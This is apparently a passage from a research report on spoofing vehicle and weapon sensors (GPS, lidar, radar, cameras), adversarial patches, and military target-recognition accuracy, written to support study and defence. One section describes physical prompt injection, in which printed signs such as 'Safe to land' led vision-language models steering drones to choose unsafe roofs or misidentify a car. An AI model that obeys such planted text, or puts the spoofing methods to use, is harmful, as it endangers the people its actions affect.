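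Many vehicles now combine satellite positions with lidar or cameras and with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. They can easily reject a sudden jump in position, but may still accept a slow drift. For example, if a tracking filter accepts any satellite position within 10 metres of its prediction, and the counterfeit position moves by one metre per update, no single step exceeds the limit. Yet after 100 updates the filter could be 100 metres off if it relies mainly on satellites. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack by Shen and colleagues that exploits this weakness even when other sensors are in use. The attack spoofs GPS when the satellite position can override the more reliable sensors, and caused enough drift to take a car off the road.

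An error in a vehicle's estimate of its own position can also cause errors in what it reports about other objects. In a simulation on recorded traffic data, Zhang and colleagues shifted a car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. Software that predicts the movements of other road users then wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. A similar error could send a strike to the wrong place. If a reconnaissance drone correctly measures that a target is 800 metres to its north but places itself 200 metres too far east, the coordinates it reports for the target will also be 200 metres too far east.

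### Adding and removing lidar points

A lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections. The distance to the reflecting surface is d = c·Δt/2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between firing and return, so a shift of one billionth of a second moves a point by 15 centimetres. Thousands of these points make up a *point cloud*, in which software looks for objects. False pulses can cause a false positive by creating points in the shape of a car that isn't there. They can also displace a real object's points, so that the software misses it.

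In the earliest attack, published in 2015, researchers recorded a lidar's pulses and sent them back. Replaying pulses can only add delay, so the false object always appears farther away than the attacker. Later attackers predicted when the lidar would fire next, which let them place points closer to the lidar, but they could inject few points. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues worked with about 60, whereas a real car close ahead produces about 2,000. They found that a learned detector was hard to fool by spoofing alone, so they searched for adversarial examples, arrangements of points that the detector would misread. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports that they claimed a success rate of 75 per cent. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) adds that the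 false obstacle appeared two to eight metres in front of a car running Baidu's Apollo driving software. Zhang and colleagues caution that such attacks optimise their point clouds in simulation, and that it is unclear how reliably a real laser could reproduce them.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, raised the number of spoofed points to about 200 and no longer needed details of the detector. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, removed real objects from the lidar data by moving their points elsewhere, for example so close to the sensor that its software discards them. This attack also required no knowledge of the detector, and they demonstrated it at distances of up to 10 metres, against a target moving at no more than 5 kilometres per hour.

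Nearly all of this work used one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine models and found that results from the VLP-16 were a poor guide to the others. On the VLP-16, better spoofing optics and electronics let them inject more than 6,000 points in shapes of their choice, including a car and a person. The points were off by about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole shape jumped by about 35 centimetres between scans. With that many points, an attacker can draw a complete car and no longer needs to find a weakness in the detector.

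Injection could not create a chosen shape on any of the six other models tested. One older model fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. The newer models vary the time between pulses at random or mark their pulses with a pattern, known as a *fingerprint*, to avoid interference from other lidars. The number of false points ranged from 28 on the Ouster OS1-32 to more than 19,000 on the Livox Horizon. But the Horizon's random timing scattered them by tens of metres, which wiped out the shapes of real objects without producing a convincing false one.

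Removing genuine points worked better against newer sensors because it needs no precise timing. Sato and colleagues flooded the receiver with rapid pulses, which replaced the genuine points with random ones. As this report uses the terms, this is closer to jamming than to spoofing.

In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested the attack outside the laboratory in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They set up a device beside a private test road that could follow the lidar on an approaching car from 110 metres away. A person drove the car at up to 60 kilometres per hour towards a pedestrian standing next to the lane, while the researchers checked whether the detection software registered the pedestrian. They made four runs at each speed. The table gives the share of readings in which the software missed the pedestrian. The attacked runs in the table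 were at 60 kilometres per hour.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attacked | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

At this speed a car needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. The Horizon has random timing but no fingerprint, and the attack on it hid the pedestrian almost continuously down to that distance. The AT128 uses fingerprinting, and the team developed a stronger attack for it that used some knowledge of how the sensor scans. This attack worked well at distances beyond 40 metres. At 20 to 30 metres it made no measurable difference, because the software missed the pedestrian half the time even without an attack. The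 paper's headline success rate of at least 96 per cent at braking distance therefore applies to the Horizon, not the AT128.

The team also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running the open-source software Autoware. Without an attack, it stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at 5 kilometres per hour. In another test, travelling at 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped in front of a wall that existed only in its lidar data. Both tests used an older lidar with a predictable firing pattern. The software found objects by grouping neighbouring points rather than using a learned detector, so false sensor data alone was enough to cause the collision.

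Lidar can also replace satellite navigation by matching a vehicle's surroundings to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) claims the first real-world spoofing of a robot's lidar positioning over a long journey. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to cities and building interiors, where earlier versions had often failed because there were many distinctive features. A vehicle that switches to lidar because its GPS seems unreliable may therefore still be vulnerable to position spoofing.

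### False echoes in radar

A radar times radio echoes in much the same way. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, describe the basic deception. The attacker receives the radar's pulse, stores it in a digital memory and plays it back after an extra delay. If θ is the time a pulse takes to reach him and return, and τ is the delay he adds, the radar reports an object at

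d = c(θ + τ)/2

Each extra microsecond an attacker waits before replaying a radar's signal adds 150 metres to the distance the radar measures. The radar measures speed from the *Doppler shift*, the change in frequency caused by a moving object, so the attacker can fake a speed by shifting the frequency of the replay. Direction is harder to fake because the signal normally arrives from wherever the attacker is.

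Most car radars transmit a continuous signal that sweeps through a range of frequencies. They calculate distance from the difference between the frequency they are sending and that of the returning echo. To create a believable false object, an attacker must match the pattern of these sweeps. Hunt, Angell and colleagues at Duke University showed in *MadRadar* (2024) that the attacker doesn't need to know this pattern in advance. Their system observed an unfamiliar radar, estimated its settings in real time and then added, hid or moved objects in the radar's output. They demonstrated the attacks in simulation and with a physical prototype. Zhang and colleagues point out that, in practice, the attacker's signal weakens with distance, hiding an object requires a signal strong enough to saturate the radar, and moving one requires an unbroken series of false signals.

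Armed forces have used this method, called *deception jamming*, for decades. In range-gate pull-off, an aircraft that a radar is tracking immediately sends back a copy of each pulse, so that the false echo coincides with the true one. It then makes the copy stronger and gradually increases the delay. The radar follows the stronger echo away from the aircraft, much as a GNSS receiver follows a counterfeit signal in a carry-off attack. The purpose is usually to protect the aircraft by making a missile miss, which doesn't in itself cause a wrongful engagement. It endangers others when a false echo prompts a launch, or when a missile that has lost its target homes in on another object.

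### Which attacks survive in a complete vehicle

Fooling a sensor does not necessarily change what a vehicle does. In a survey, Zhang and colleagues traced each published attack from the sensor through detection, tracking and prediction to a physical effect such as a collision. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only four against a system that combined several sensors. The table summarises the survey's assessment.

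| Attack | How it could affect the vehicle | What often stops it |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS spoofing | The false position outweighs the other sensors and the error grows slowly, so that the vehicle leaves its route or the road | Inertial sensors, lidar and cameras that disagree |
| Adding lidar points | A false object persists over several scans and lidar dominates the combined picture, so that the vehicle brakes | Random timing, and the many points needed for a close object |
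| Removing lidar points | A real object vanishes from scan after scan, so that the vehicle hits it | A camera that still detects the object |
| Radar spoofing | A vehicle relying on radar alone brakes for a false object or hits a hidden one | Distance, and the precise control that the attack requires |

Tracking software tolerates a few missed detections, so an attack that hides an object has to succeed almost continuously, but a false object can persist even if it appears only intermittently. In one of the survey's examples, a false car at medium range is too far away to make the victim vehicle brake. If the false car moves consistently for long enough, however, the prediction software may forecast a collision and cause the vehicle to brake.

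In one of the survey's own experiments, on recorded traffic data, switching an object's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracking software discard the car's history and start again. If military tracking software used labels in the same way, a brief misidentification could erase the record that an aircraft had been flying like an airliner. In another experiment, delaying the lidar data by one second made a system that combined camera and lidar miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

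Other attacks fail because real driving software has safeguards that research prototypes lack. Apollo, for instance, smooths the paths of other vehicles and may not predict the movement of a nearly stationary object, so an attack that relied on a wrong prediction about a parked car would fail against it. These assessments of which attacks survive are mostly expert judgments, because the survey's causal paths were built by hand from the published papers. Fifteen specialists who reviewed the results largely agreed with them, but only 53 per cent approved of how the method handled uncertainty.

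The gap in testing on combined sensors remains. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a separate survey of 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025, again found that most attacked one kind of sensor at a time. Newer tests do account for changes over time. *ATLAS* (2026), for example, adds simulated lidar attacks of varying strength to successive scans from drives recorded by Waymo, a robotaxi company. But it tests detection software on altered recordings, with no vehicle in motion.

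### Signal authentication and its limits

One defence is to make signals hard to forge. Galileo has offered this to civilian users since July 2025 through its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each participating satellite sends a short code for authenticating its navigation data, then releases the key needed to check that code about half a minute later. A forger can't produce a valid code in time without the key. The receiver must already know the approximate time from another source, or an attacker could delay the whole broadcast until the key is public and then use it to forge codes.

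A receiver using OSNMA must wait before it can confirm the data, and it needs equipment that supports the service. OSNMA authenticates the contents of the message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with their valid codes. If the attacker does this quickly enough, a receiver that locks on to the rebroadcast will compute the position of the attacker's recording antenna instead of its own.

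Lidar fingerprinting is a simpler kind of authentication that manufacturers designed to prevent interference rather than attacks. A more complex fingerprint would be harder to imitate, but it requires more laser pulses for each measurement. Sato and colleagues explain that the extra pulses could exceed eye-safety limits and shorten the lidar's range. Random timing needs no extra pulses and prevents attackers from creating shapes of their choice, but it doesn't stop the flooding attack.

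Flooding should be easy to notice because it leaves a distinctive cloud of random points. Sato and colleagues recommend that vehicles check for this pattern and respond cautiously, such as by slowing down. Recovering the hidden scene is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that existing countermeasures can't prevent serious failures such as missing a pedestrian, because the attacked point cloud contains almost no usable structure. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full record of light reaching the sensor, which contains more information than the point cloud. Detecting that a weapon's sensor is blinded may be enough to prevent a wrongful shot, if the weapon then holds its fire.

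### Checking sensors against time and each other

Consistency checks flag readings that cannot all be true. An object should not jump 50 metres between two scans, and a solid car should block the lidar's view of whatever is behind it. In radar, the speed measured from the Doppler shift should match the rate at which the distance changes. An attacker who fakes only the distance will fail that test, but one who also fakes a matching Doppler shift can pass.

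Fang and colleagues studied a related weakness in software that learns what normal sensor data looks like. Such software will flag an impossible path, but an attacker can substitute a possible one that the object isn't following, so a false track that moves like a real aircraft would pass. The team therefore added a second check, which predicts what an uncompromised sensor should report next and discards readings too far from the prediction. Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, it performed almost as well as a system given a list of the sensors under attack. For attackers who did know, the team added further checks, which greatly reduced the worst-case error but made estimates slightly worse when there was no attack.

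The US Office of Naval Research funded this work, though its example application is networks of civilian vehicles. The predictions depend on earlier data that the software classified as genuine, so the method is likely to be weakest if the deception had already started when tracking began.

Inertial sensors provide a check that doesn't rely on outside signals. Nagata and colleagues report that comparing a robot's lidar position with the movement recorded by its inertial sensors detected their own attack and reduced the resulting drift. Small inertial errors accumulate, so the comparison is most reliable over short periods. Acoustic and electromagnetic attacks can also disturb inertial sensors, although Zhang and colleagues note that the attacker usually has to be very close.

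Combining different kinds of sensor generally makes a system harder to deceive, but an attacker can target the rule that combines their readings. A camera measures direction well and distance poorly. Khan and colleagues describe an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that exploits this by placing false lidar points along the camera's line of sight to a real car. The camera detects a car in that direction, the lidar detects one at the wrong distance, and the software treats the two as one object. The attacker deceives only the lidar, and the camera's correct reading makes the false position more credible.

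Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack that deceived a camera with an infrared laser and a lidar with false pulses at the same time. The combined system detected a nonexistent object with high confidence, as in the situation described earlier, where two deceived sensors make a false alarm look certain. Because the attack was a digital simulation, it shows that the fusion software can fail in this way, but not that anyone could aim both signals accurately at a moving vehicle. Sato and colleagues think sensor fusion improves robustness but is far from a sufficient defence, partly because highly automated cars rely so heavily on lidar.

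### What carries over to weapons

Military sensors time signals in the same way as civilian ones, so the same physical principles of spoofing apply to them. The success rates from these experiments can't be applied to military systems, because they depend on the particular sensor and software. The VLP-16 results did not hold even for newer commercial lidars.

Military GPS differs from civilian GPS mainly in its encryption, which prevents an attacker from generating convincing counterfeit signals as the Texas researchers did for a civilian receiver. An attacker can still jam the signals or try to rebroadcast genuine ones. A small drone with a commercial receiver lacks the protection of encryption, even when a military flies it. Lidar matters mainly for ground robots and for drones that fly close to obstacles, because long-range targeting relies more on radar and cameras. Radar deception is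 most clearly relevant to military systems, since researchers studying cars adapted a technique that air forces already used.

Some limits on spoofing that protect cars would not protect a weapon. Zhang and colleagues found that a false object usually has to appear close to a car to cause dangerous braking, and that close objects are the hardest to fake because the sensor should record them in detail. An air-defence battery reacts to objects many kilometres away, which return little detail even when they are real. A false track at long range would therefore be easier to create and more likely to provoke a response.

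Cars and weapons also differ in how they can safely respond to a suspected attack. A car can slow down, usually with little harm. If an air defense battery holds its fire whenever its sensors disagree, an enemy can easily disable it, and the crew may be the next target if the aircraft is real. Commanders may therefore set a weapon to tolerate more disagreement between sensors than a carmaker would, which would let more false tracks through.

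The vehicle experiments also didn't test identification. A car brakes for any solid obstacle, so its software doesn't need to decide whether the object is hostile. A false echo can cause a shot only if it is also identified as hostile, or if the weapon or its crew treats an unidentified object on a threatening course as an enemy.

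## Experiments that deceive image recognition and target tracking

Software that interprets camera images has to classify objects, a step that the lidar and radar experiments on vehicles left out. An attacker may try to hide a target, which normally prevents a shot, or to steer a tracker that is already following one, which gives a drone the wrong location for its target. An attacker may also try to make a harmless object look hostile. Only this third kind of attack directly produces a wrongful identification, and researchers seldom test it on the sensors that weapons use.

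### Making a printed pattern survive the camera

The pixel attacks described earlier assume the attacker can edit the image file. An attacker using a physical *adversarial patch* can only place a printed pattern in the scene, where distance, angle and light change how it appears in the image. A pattern tuned to a single photograph may therefore fail in the next one.

Attackers get around this by tuning the pattern on many simulated photographs at once. A program pastes the pattern into images, each time randomly turning, resizing, brightening or darkening it. It then runs the detector and adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's score for the object. In a simplified version of the formula used by Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, the program looks for the pattern P that minimises

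E[S(x, t(P))] + δ·N(P) + γ·V(P)

Here S is the detector's highest score for an object in image x after the program has added the altered pattern t(P), and E is the average over all images and alterations. N penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, V penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and δ and γ set the weight of each penalty. Averaging favours a pattern that works fairly well in many conditions over one that works perfectly in a single condition.

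Simulated changes to an object's appearance never match reality completely. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), a patch designed on a computer to hide a cup had no effect once printed, and the detector still reported the cup with a confidence of 1.0. The researchers then optimised the pattern while projecting it onto the real cup, and the detector missed the cup.

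Some "real-world" tests are far from field conditions. Those in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale models of an Audi. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that most studies report results for only a few viewpoints or distances. *PADetBench* (2024), which reviewed more than forty physical attacks, found that most experiments lacked fair comparisons. A higher success rate in one paper than in another is therefore weak evidence of a stronger attack.

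### Vehicles seen from above

Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, an older object detector that they had trained further on overhead photographs of cars, with full access to the model. In the digital test they measured mean average precision, a score that falls with both missed cars and false alarms. The score dropped from 56.2 per cent to 6.0 with an optimised patch on the car's roof, and to 7.5 with printed strips around the car. They attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns. But a random pattern on the roof cut the score to 20.0 per cent, about 70 per cent of the drop caused by the optimised roof patch, so much of the effect may come from covering the roof.

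In the physical test, cameras recorded three cars from a height of about 40 metres beside a street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. On the street, the roof patch lowered the detector's average score for the car to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. The strips, which had lowered the score most in the digital test, left it at 43 and 75 per cent. In the car park, the roof patch left the score at 51 and 75 per cent in two of the tests in sunlight. The table of physical results cites earlier work by Du and colleagues, so these figures may not be new. How often the detector would miss a car altogether depends on the threshold its operator sets.

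Patches optimised with simulated rain, fog and snow generally lowered the detector's score less than patches optimised without them, so Woo and Lee conclude that simulating weather doesn't help the attacker. It did help by their other measure, mean average precision, which fell slightly further for every patch position.

Newer attacks try to fool people as well as software. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a method that adapts a vehicle's appearance to its surroundings, and reports that the camouflage also works in the physical world and on detectors the attacker has never examined. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing meant to hide military personnel from both reconnaissance drones and human observers.

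### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that a surface gives off, so a pattern made only of visible colours may not appear in the image. Attackers instead make parts of a person or vehicle look colder or warmer than they are. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) presents a cold patch that works on different people and poses without being redesigned for each. In digital tests, it worked on nine pedestrian detectors and five sets of infrared images. The search for the design was black-box, meaning it used only the detector's outputs. The success rate in physical tests was 92.59 per cent.

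A single printed patch can also deceive a thermal camera and an ordinary camera at the same time, even though they work on different physical principles. *CDUPatch* (2025) relies on different printed colours producing different thermal readings. Its designers predicted those readings and chose colours that would mislead detectors combining both kinds of image. They placed the patch on top of a real car and tested it on models they had not used to design it. It worked at distances of 10 to 100 metres.

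The 100-metre limit matters for weapons because a seeker several kilometres away would record the patch as very few pixels. *AdvDyn* (2026) argues that existing thermal attacks are also poorly suited to open environments because they are static while conditions change. It proposes a patch with adjustable *emissivity*, which is how strongly a surface radiates heat at a given temperature.

### Radar images

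A synthetic-aperture radar sends pulses from successive points along its flight path and combines the echoes into an image. The radar works at night and through smoke and cloud. People find the images hard to interpret, so a military force is likely to rely on software to identify the objects in them.

In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on such software. They used MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles, and AConvNet, a classifier that correctly identified 99.6 per cent of its test images. The simulated attacker knew the classifier but not the direction from which the radar would image the vehicle. He placed four *corner reflectors*, each made of metal plates that send a pulse back towards the radar, on and around the vehicle. AConvNet then mislabelled 69.1 per cent of the images it had labelled correctly before. It mislabelled 82.2 per cent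 with eight reflectors and 40.7 per cent with three.

When the team chose the positions at random, the error rate was only 7.4 per cent, so bright spots alone don't explain the errors. The positions calculated for AConvNet also fooled AlexNet, a different classifier, in 76.9 per cent of cases. Another classifier, MobileNetV2, was more resistant.

Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a radar in flight. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, claim only "strong potential" for a physical version of their attack, which would use electronic jamming. Radar classifiers may also fail without an attack. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) found that they often give more weight to the background than to the target. A classifier that has learned to associate a type of ground with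 tanks could mistake a tractor parked on that ground for a tank.

### How an umbrella draws in a tracking drone

Many consumer drones can follow a person. The user marks the person in one video frame, and a neural network called a *single-object tracker* draws a box around that person in each later frame. The flight software estimates distance from the size of the box. An object of height s at distance d appears

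p = f·s/d

pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the box shrinks, the software concludes that the person is moving away and flies closer until the box regains its original size.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, exploited this with a printed umbrella. The person being followed opens it towards the drone, and the pattern causes the tracker to draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. If the umbrella is λ times the person's height and the false box is r times the umbrella's height, a drone that started at distance d₀ will stop at

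d = λ·r·d₀

For example, if the umbrella is as tall as the person and the false box is half that height, a drone following at 12 metres will move in to 6 metres. The team also designed patterns that draw the drone closer still. As it approaches and its camera resolves more detail, the tracker picks out smaller and smaller parts of the pattern.

The researchers first tested umbrellas designed with full knowledge of four trackers: MixFormer and three versions of SiamRPN. For safety, an operator carried the drone instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and moving towards the umbrella until the box regained its original size. Both umbrellas with the progressive pattern brought the drone within half a metre in every run, and the four without it never did. All six scored 100 per cent for bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but some runs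 started inside that range.

The team then flew three commercial drones without knowing what trackers they used, making ten flights with each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 80% |

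Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones. It had a simpler pattern that resembled a standing person and lacked the progressive effect. The progressive patterns depended more on the quirks of the tracker they were designed for. In digital tests, the successful pattern had fooled trackers it wasn't designed for only 18.2 per cent of the time on average, by a strict measure. A low score in such a test therefore doesn't rule out success against a real product.

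The attack also worked with passers-by in view. Xie and colleagues expected it to be used both against police drones and by people defending themselves against stalkers or armed drones. The drone miscalculated the distance to the person it was meant to follow, but it didn't switch to someone else. The attack would cause a wrongful engagement only if an armed drone hit bystanders as it closed in or its tracker locked on to another person, and the experiments tested neither possibility.

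### Written signs that a drone treats as instructions

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and responds in text. Developers have begun using such models to help drones and robots make decisions. Because the model can read writing in a camera image, it may treat a sign as an instruction. Using a sign to manipulate the model in this way is a form of *prompt injection*.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5. The attacker could query the model and knew its standing instructions, but had no access to its internal workings. A program searched for the wording and colours most likely to produce the answer the attacker wanted. The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal on images not used in the search.

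| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone lands on an unsafe roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone picks the wrong car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car takes an unsafe action | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

InternVL2.5 often made the error even when no sign was present, so the sign affected it less than the success rates suggest. OpenAI has since released several newer models, and these figures don't show how those models would respond.

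The team added the signs to the images digitally. In a flight simulator, a drone that had always chosen the safer of two roofs landed on the less safe one in 92 per cent of runs when it carried the words "Safe to land". The only physical test used a small ground robot with another robot in its path. A printed sign raised GPT-4o's share of wrong "proceed" decisions from 4 per cent to 88 per cent when placed on the obstacle and to 93 per cent when placed beside the route. For InternVL2.5, the share rose from 17 per cent to 54 and 42 per cent respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's answer mentioned a possible collision and then cited the sign as a reason to go ahead.

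A sign's appearance mattered as well as its wording. In the landing task, plain signs with wording chosen by the program succeeded against GPT-4o 25.5 per cent of the time, and this rose to 72.8 per cent when the program also chose the colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in some of the driving tests, so bystanders might not understand a sign that the software acts on.

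Later attacks are designed for an attacker who knows less. In both *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which concerns wearable devices, the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask the model. In *Devil in the Lens*, the attacker knows only the type of scene, and chooses text that would look natural there and affect the answers to many likely questions.

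### How often researchers test false identification

The wrong-car task in *CHAI* is the clearest test of false identification among these experiments. It used CloudTrack, drone software in which a detector finds cars and a vision-language model then checks which one matches a description. The task was to find a missing Santa Cruz Police Department patrol car in a scene containing an unmarked police car and a black civilian sports car. When the researchers added "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" to the sports car, the software reported it as the patrol car. In a military search for an enemy command vehicle, the same error could put a civilian car on a target list.

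The radar experiment by Lemeire and colleagues is less direct evidence. They counted any wrong label as a success, so a tank misread as another military vehicle counted as much as one misread as something harmless. They also put the reflectors around military vehicles and didn't try to make a civilian lorry look like a tank.

| Goal | What the experiments achieved | What a wrongful engagement would still require |
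|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Detectors missed people or vehicles, or gave them lower scores | The hidden person or object would have stopped the attack |
| Steering | Consumer drones flew too close to the person they were following | The drone harms others, or its tracker moves to someone else |
| False identification | Simulated drone software took a civilian car for a police car | The force considers the false identity hostile and nobody catches the error |

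There seems to be no published count of experiments by goal, but most of the recent work on aerial and thermal images concerns hiding objects from detectors. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that in research on detecting people, too, an attack succeeds if the detector fails to find the person. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), the first physical camouflage attack on vehicle detectors was also meant to hide the vehicle. Research on autonomous vehicles focuses more on misclassification. Of five defences that Xie and colleagues compare, four address misclassification and two address attacks that make a nonexistent object appear.

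Researchers probably emphasize hiding partly because armies want to conceal their own vehicles and many civilians want to avoid surveillance. Hiding may also be technically easier, because the attacker only has to push a detection score below a threshold, whereas causing a false identification means making the model report one particular label from frame to frame. An enemy who wants a force to waste missiles or kill civilians can also use an ordinary decoy or false markings, which don't depend on a flaw in a particular model.

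The high success rates for hiding are therefore weak evidence of how often a patch could provoke an attack on a civilian. They are more relevant to counting civilians near a target, because the count could miss someone who wears a patterned shirt to avoid surveillance.

### Defences and attackers who adapt to them

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacked images, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with handwritten digits. It requires extra computation because developers have to generate the attacks, and the resulting model may still fail against kinds of attack missing from its training data. *PBCAT* (2025) applies the method to attacks that someone could print or wear, rather than to small changes in pixel values. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training designed for single-object trackers.

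*Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within stated limits will succeed, even if the attacker adapts to the defence. DetectorGuard, a 2021 system described in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), gives such a guarantee against patches that hide objects. It reduced performance on ordinary images by less than 1 per cent. The guarantee covers only the objects that the system can certify, and it doesn't cover patches that make a harmless object look hostile.

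Other defences look for the patch and try to remove its influence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images. Attackers could get past many of the defences if they knew about them and designed their patches accordingly. Defences that used complex or partly random models held up better, as did those based on properties common to all patches. A defence's success in locating patches was a poor guide to how well it worked. The detector's accuracy in finding the attacked object afterwards was a better guide.

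Trackers can also check whether an object's appearance and movement are plausible over time. Xie and colleagues tested three such defences, two of them against both their normal patterns and patterns adapted to the defence. PercepGuard, which checks whether the tracking box behaves like a pedestrian's, raised an alarm in 60.7 per cent of cases with the normal patterns and 2.8 per cent with the adapted ones. For VOGUES, which compares the tracker's output with a separate estimate of the person's pose, the alarm rate fell from 88.8 to 52.4 per cent. VOGUES also raised an alarm for 66.3 per cent of ordinary umbrellas, so its operators would have to accept many false alarms or make it less sensitive. Adapting the patterns to these two defences lowered the attack's digital success rate by at most about ten percentage points. The third defence, VisionGuard, looks for abrupt changes in the drone's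 movement, and in simulation it missed the attack at every setting tested.

Computing time also limits the choice of defences. Xie and colleagues describe a tracker defence that repeatedly cleans each image before use, but they consider it too slow for a drone following a moving person.

Burbano and colleagues propose filtering text out of images, training models to resist written commands, and developing guarantees like those developed against adversarial patches, but they tested none of these. Requiring proof that an instruction comes from an authorised person works only if those people are specified in advance. Software that ignored all writing would resist malicious signs but would also miss the word "ambulance" on a van.

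## Military trials of target recognition

University researchers ran most of the experiments above, and armed forces have disclosed far less about their own recognition software. The three most cited military results date from 2024 or earlier, and each became public indirectly, through an official's remarks, a news report or a book.

### Accuracy in an Air Force test and in Project Maven

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The news site Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well when its sensor searched for one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said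 that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" with this data, yet estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent. He blamed the training data.

If 90 per cent was the program's average confidence, it exceeded the program's accuracy by 65 percentage points, four times the gap that Guo and colleagues measured in their overconfident 110-layer network. But the article doesn't name the program or give the number of images, the accuracy in the first condition or the way the Air Force counted a correct answer. The 25 per cent figure could mean that the program missed three missiles out of four, which would make it of little use, or that it reported three lorries as missiles for every missile it correctly identified, which could get civilians killed. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the test can't show which of them caused the drop.

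The result came from distribution shift, not deception, although the article calls it a reminder that an enemy could exploit such software with false data. Armed forces are especially exposed to distribution shift because they may have plenty of overhead imagery but very few pictures of an enemy's missiles from other angles. For this reason, developers increasingly add artificially generated pictures to the training data.

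The best-known comparison with people comes from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. Livingstone (2026) still used these figures in March 2026 in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, and there seem to be no newer public ones. Livingstone also writes that the Air Force programme scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", although Simpson had described only a test with data from a second sensor.

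The published accounts of the Maven comparison don't give the number of images or the mix of objects, or say whether the analysts and the software worked from the same images. They also give no figure for analysts in bad weather, so the software's fall below 30 per cent doesn't show how much better people would have done. As with the Air Force test, the rate doesn't separate missed objects from false identifications. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven's interface lets users validate labels, so the rate presumably describes the software's labels before anyone reviewed them.

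Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a higher, earlier accuracy figure of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and types of building, a week into Maven's first combat trials. That algorithm worked on video from one model of reconnaissance drone, so the later 60 per cent does not necessarily mean that the software got worse. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. This one correct identification shows only that the links from image to launcher worked, and it provides no error rate.

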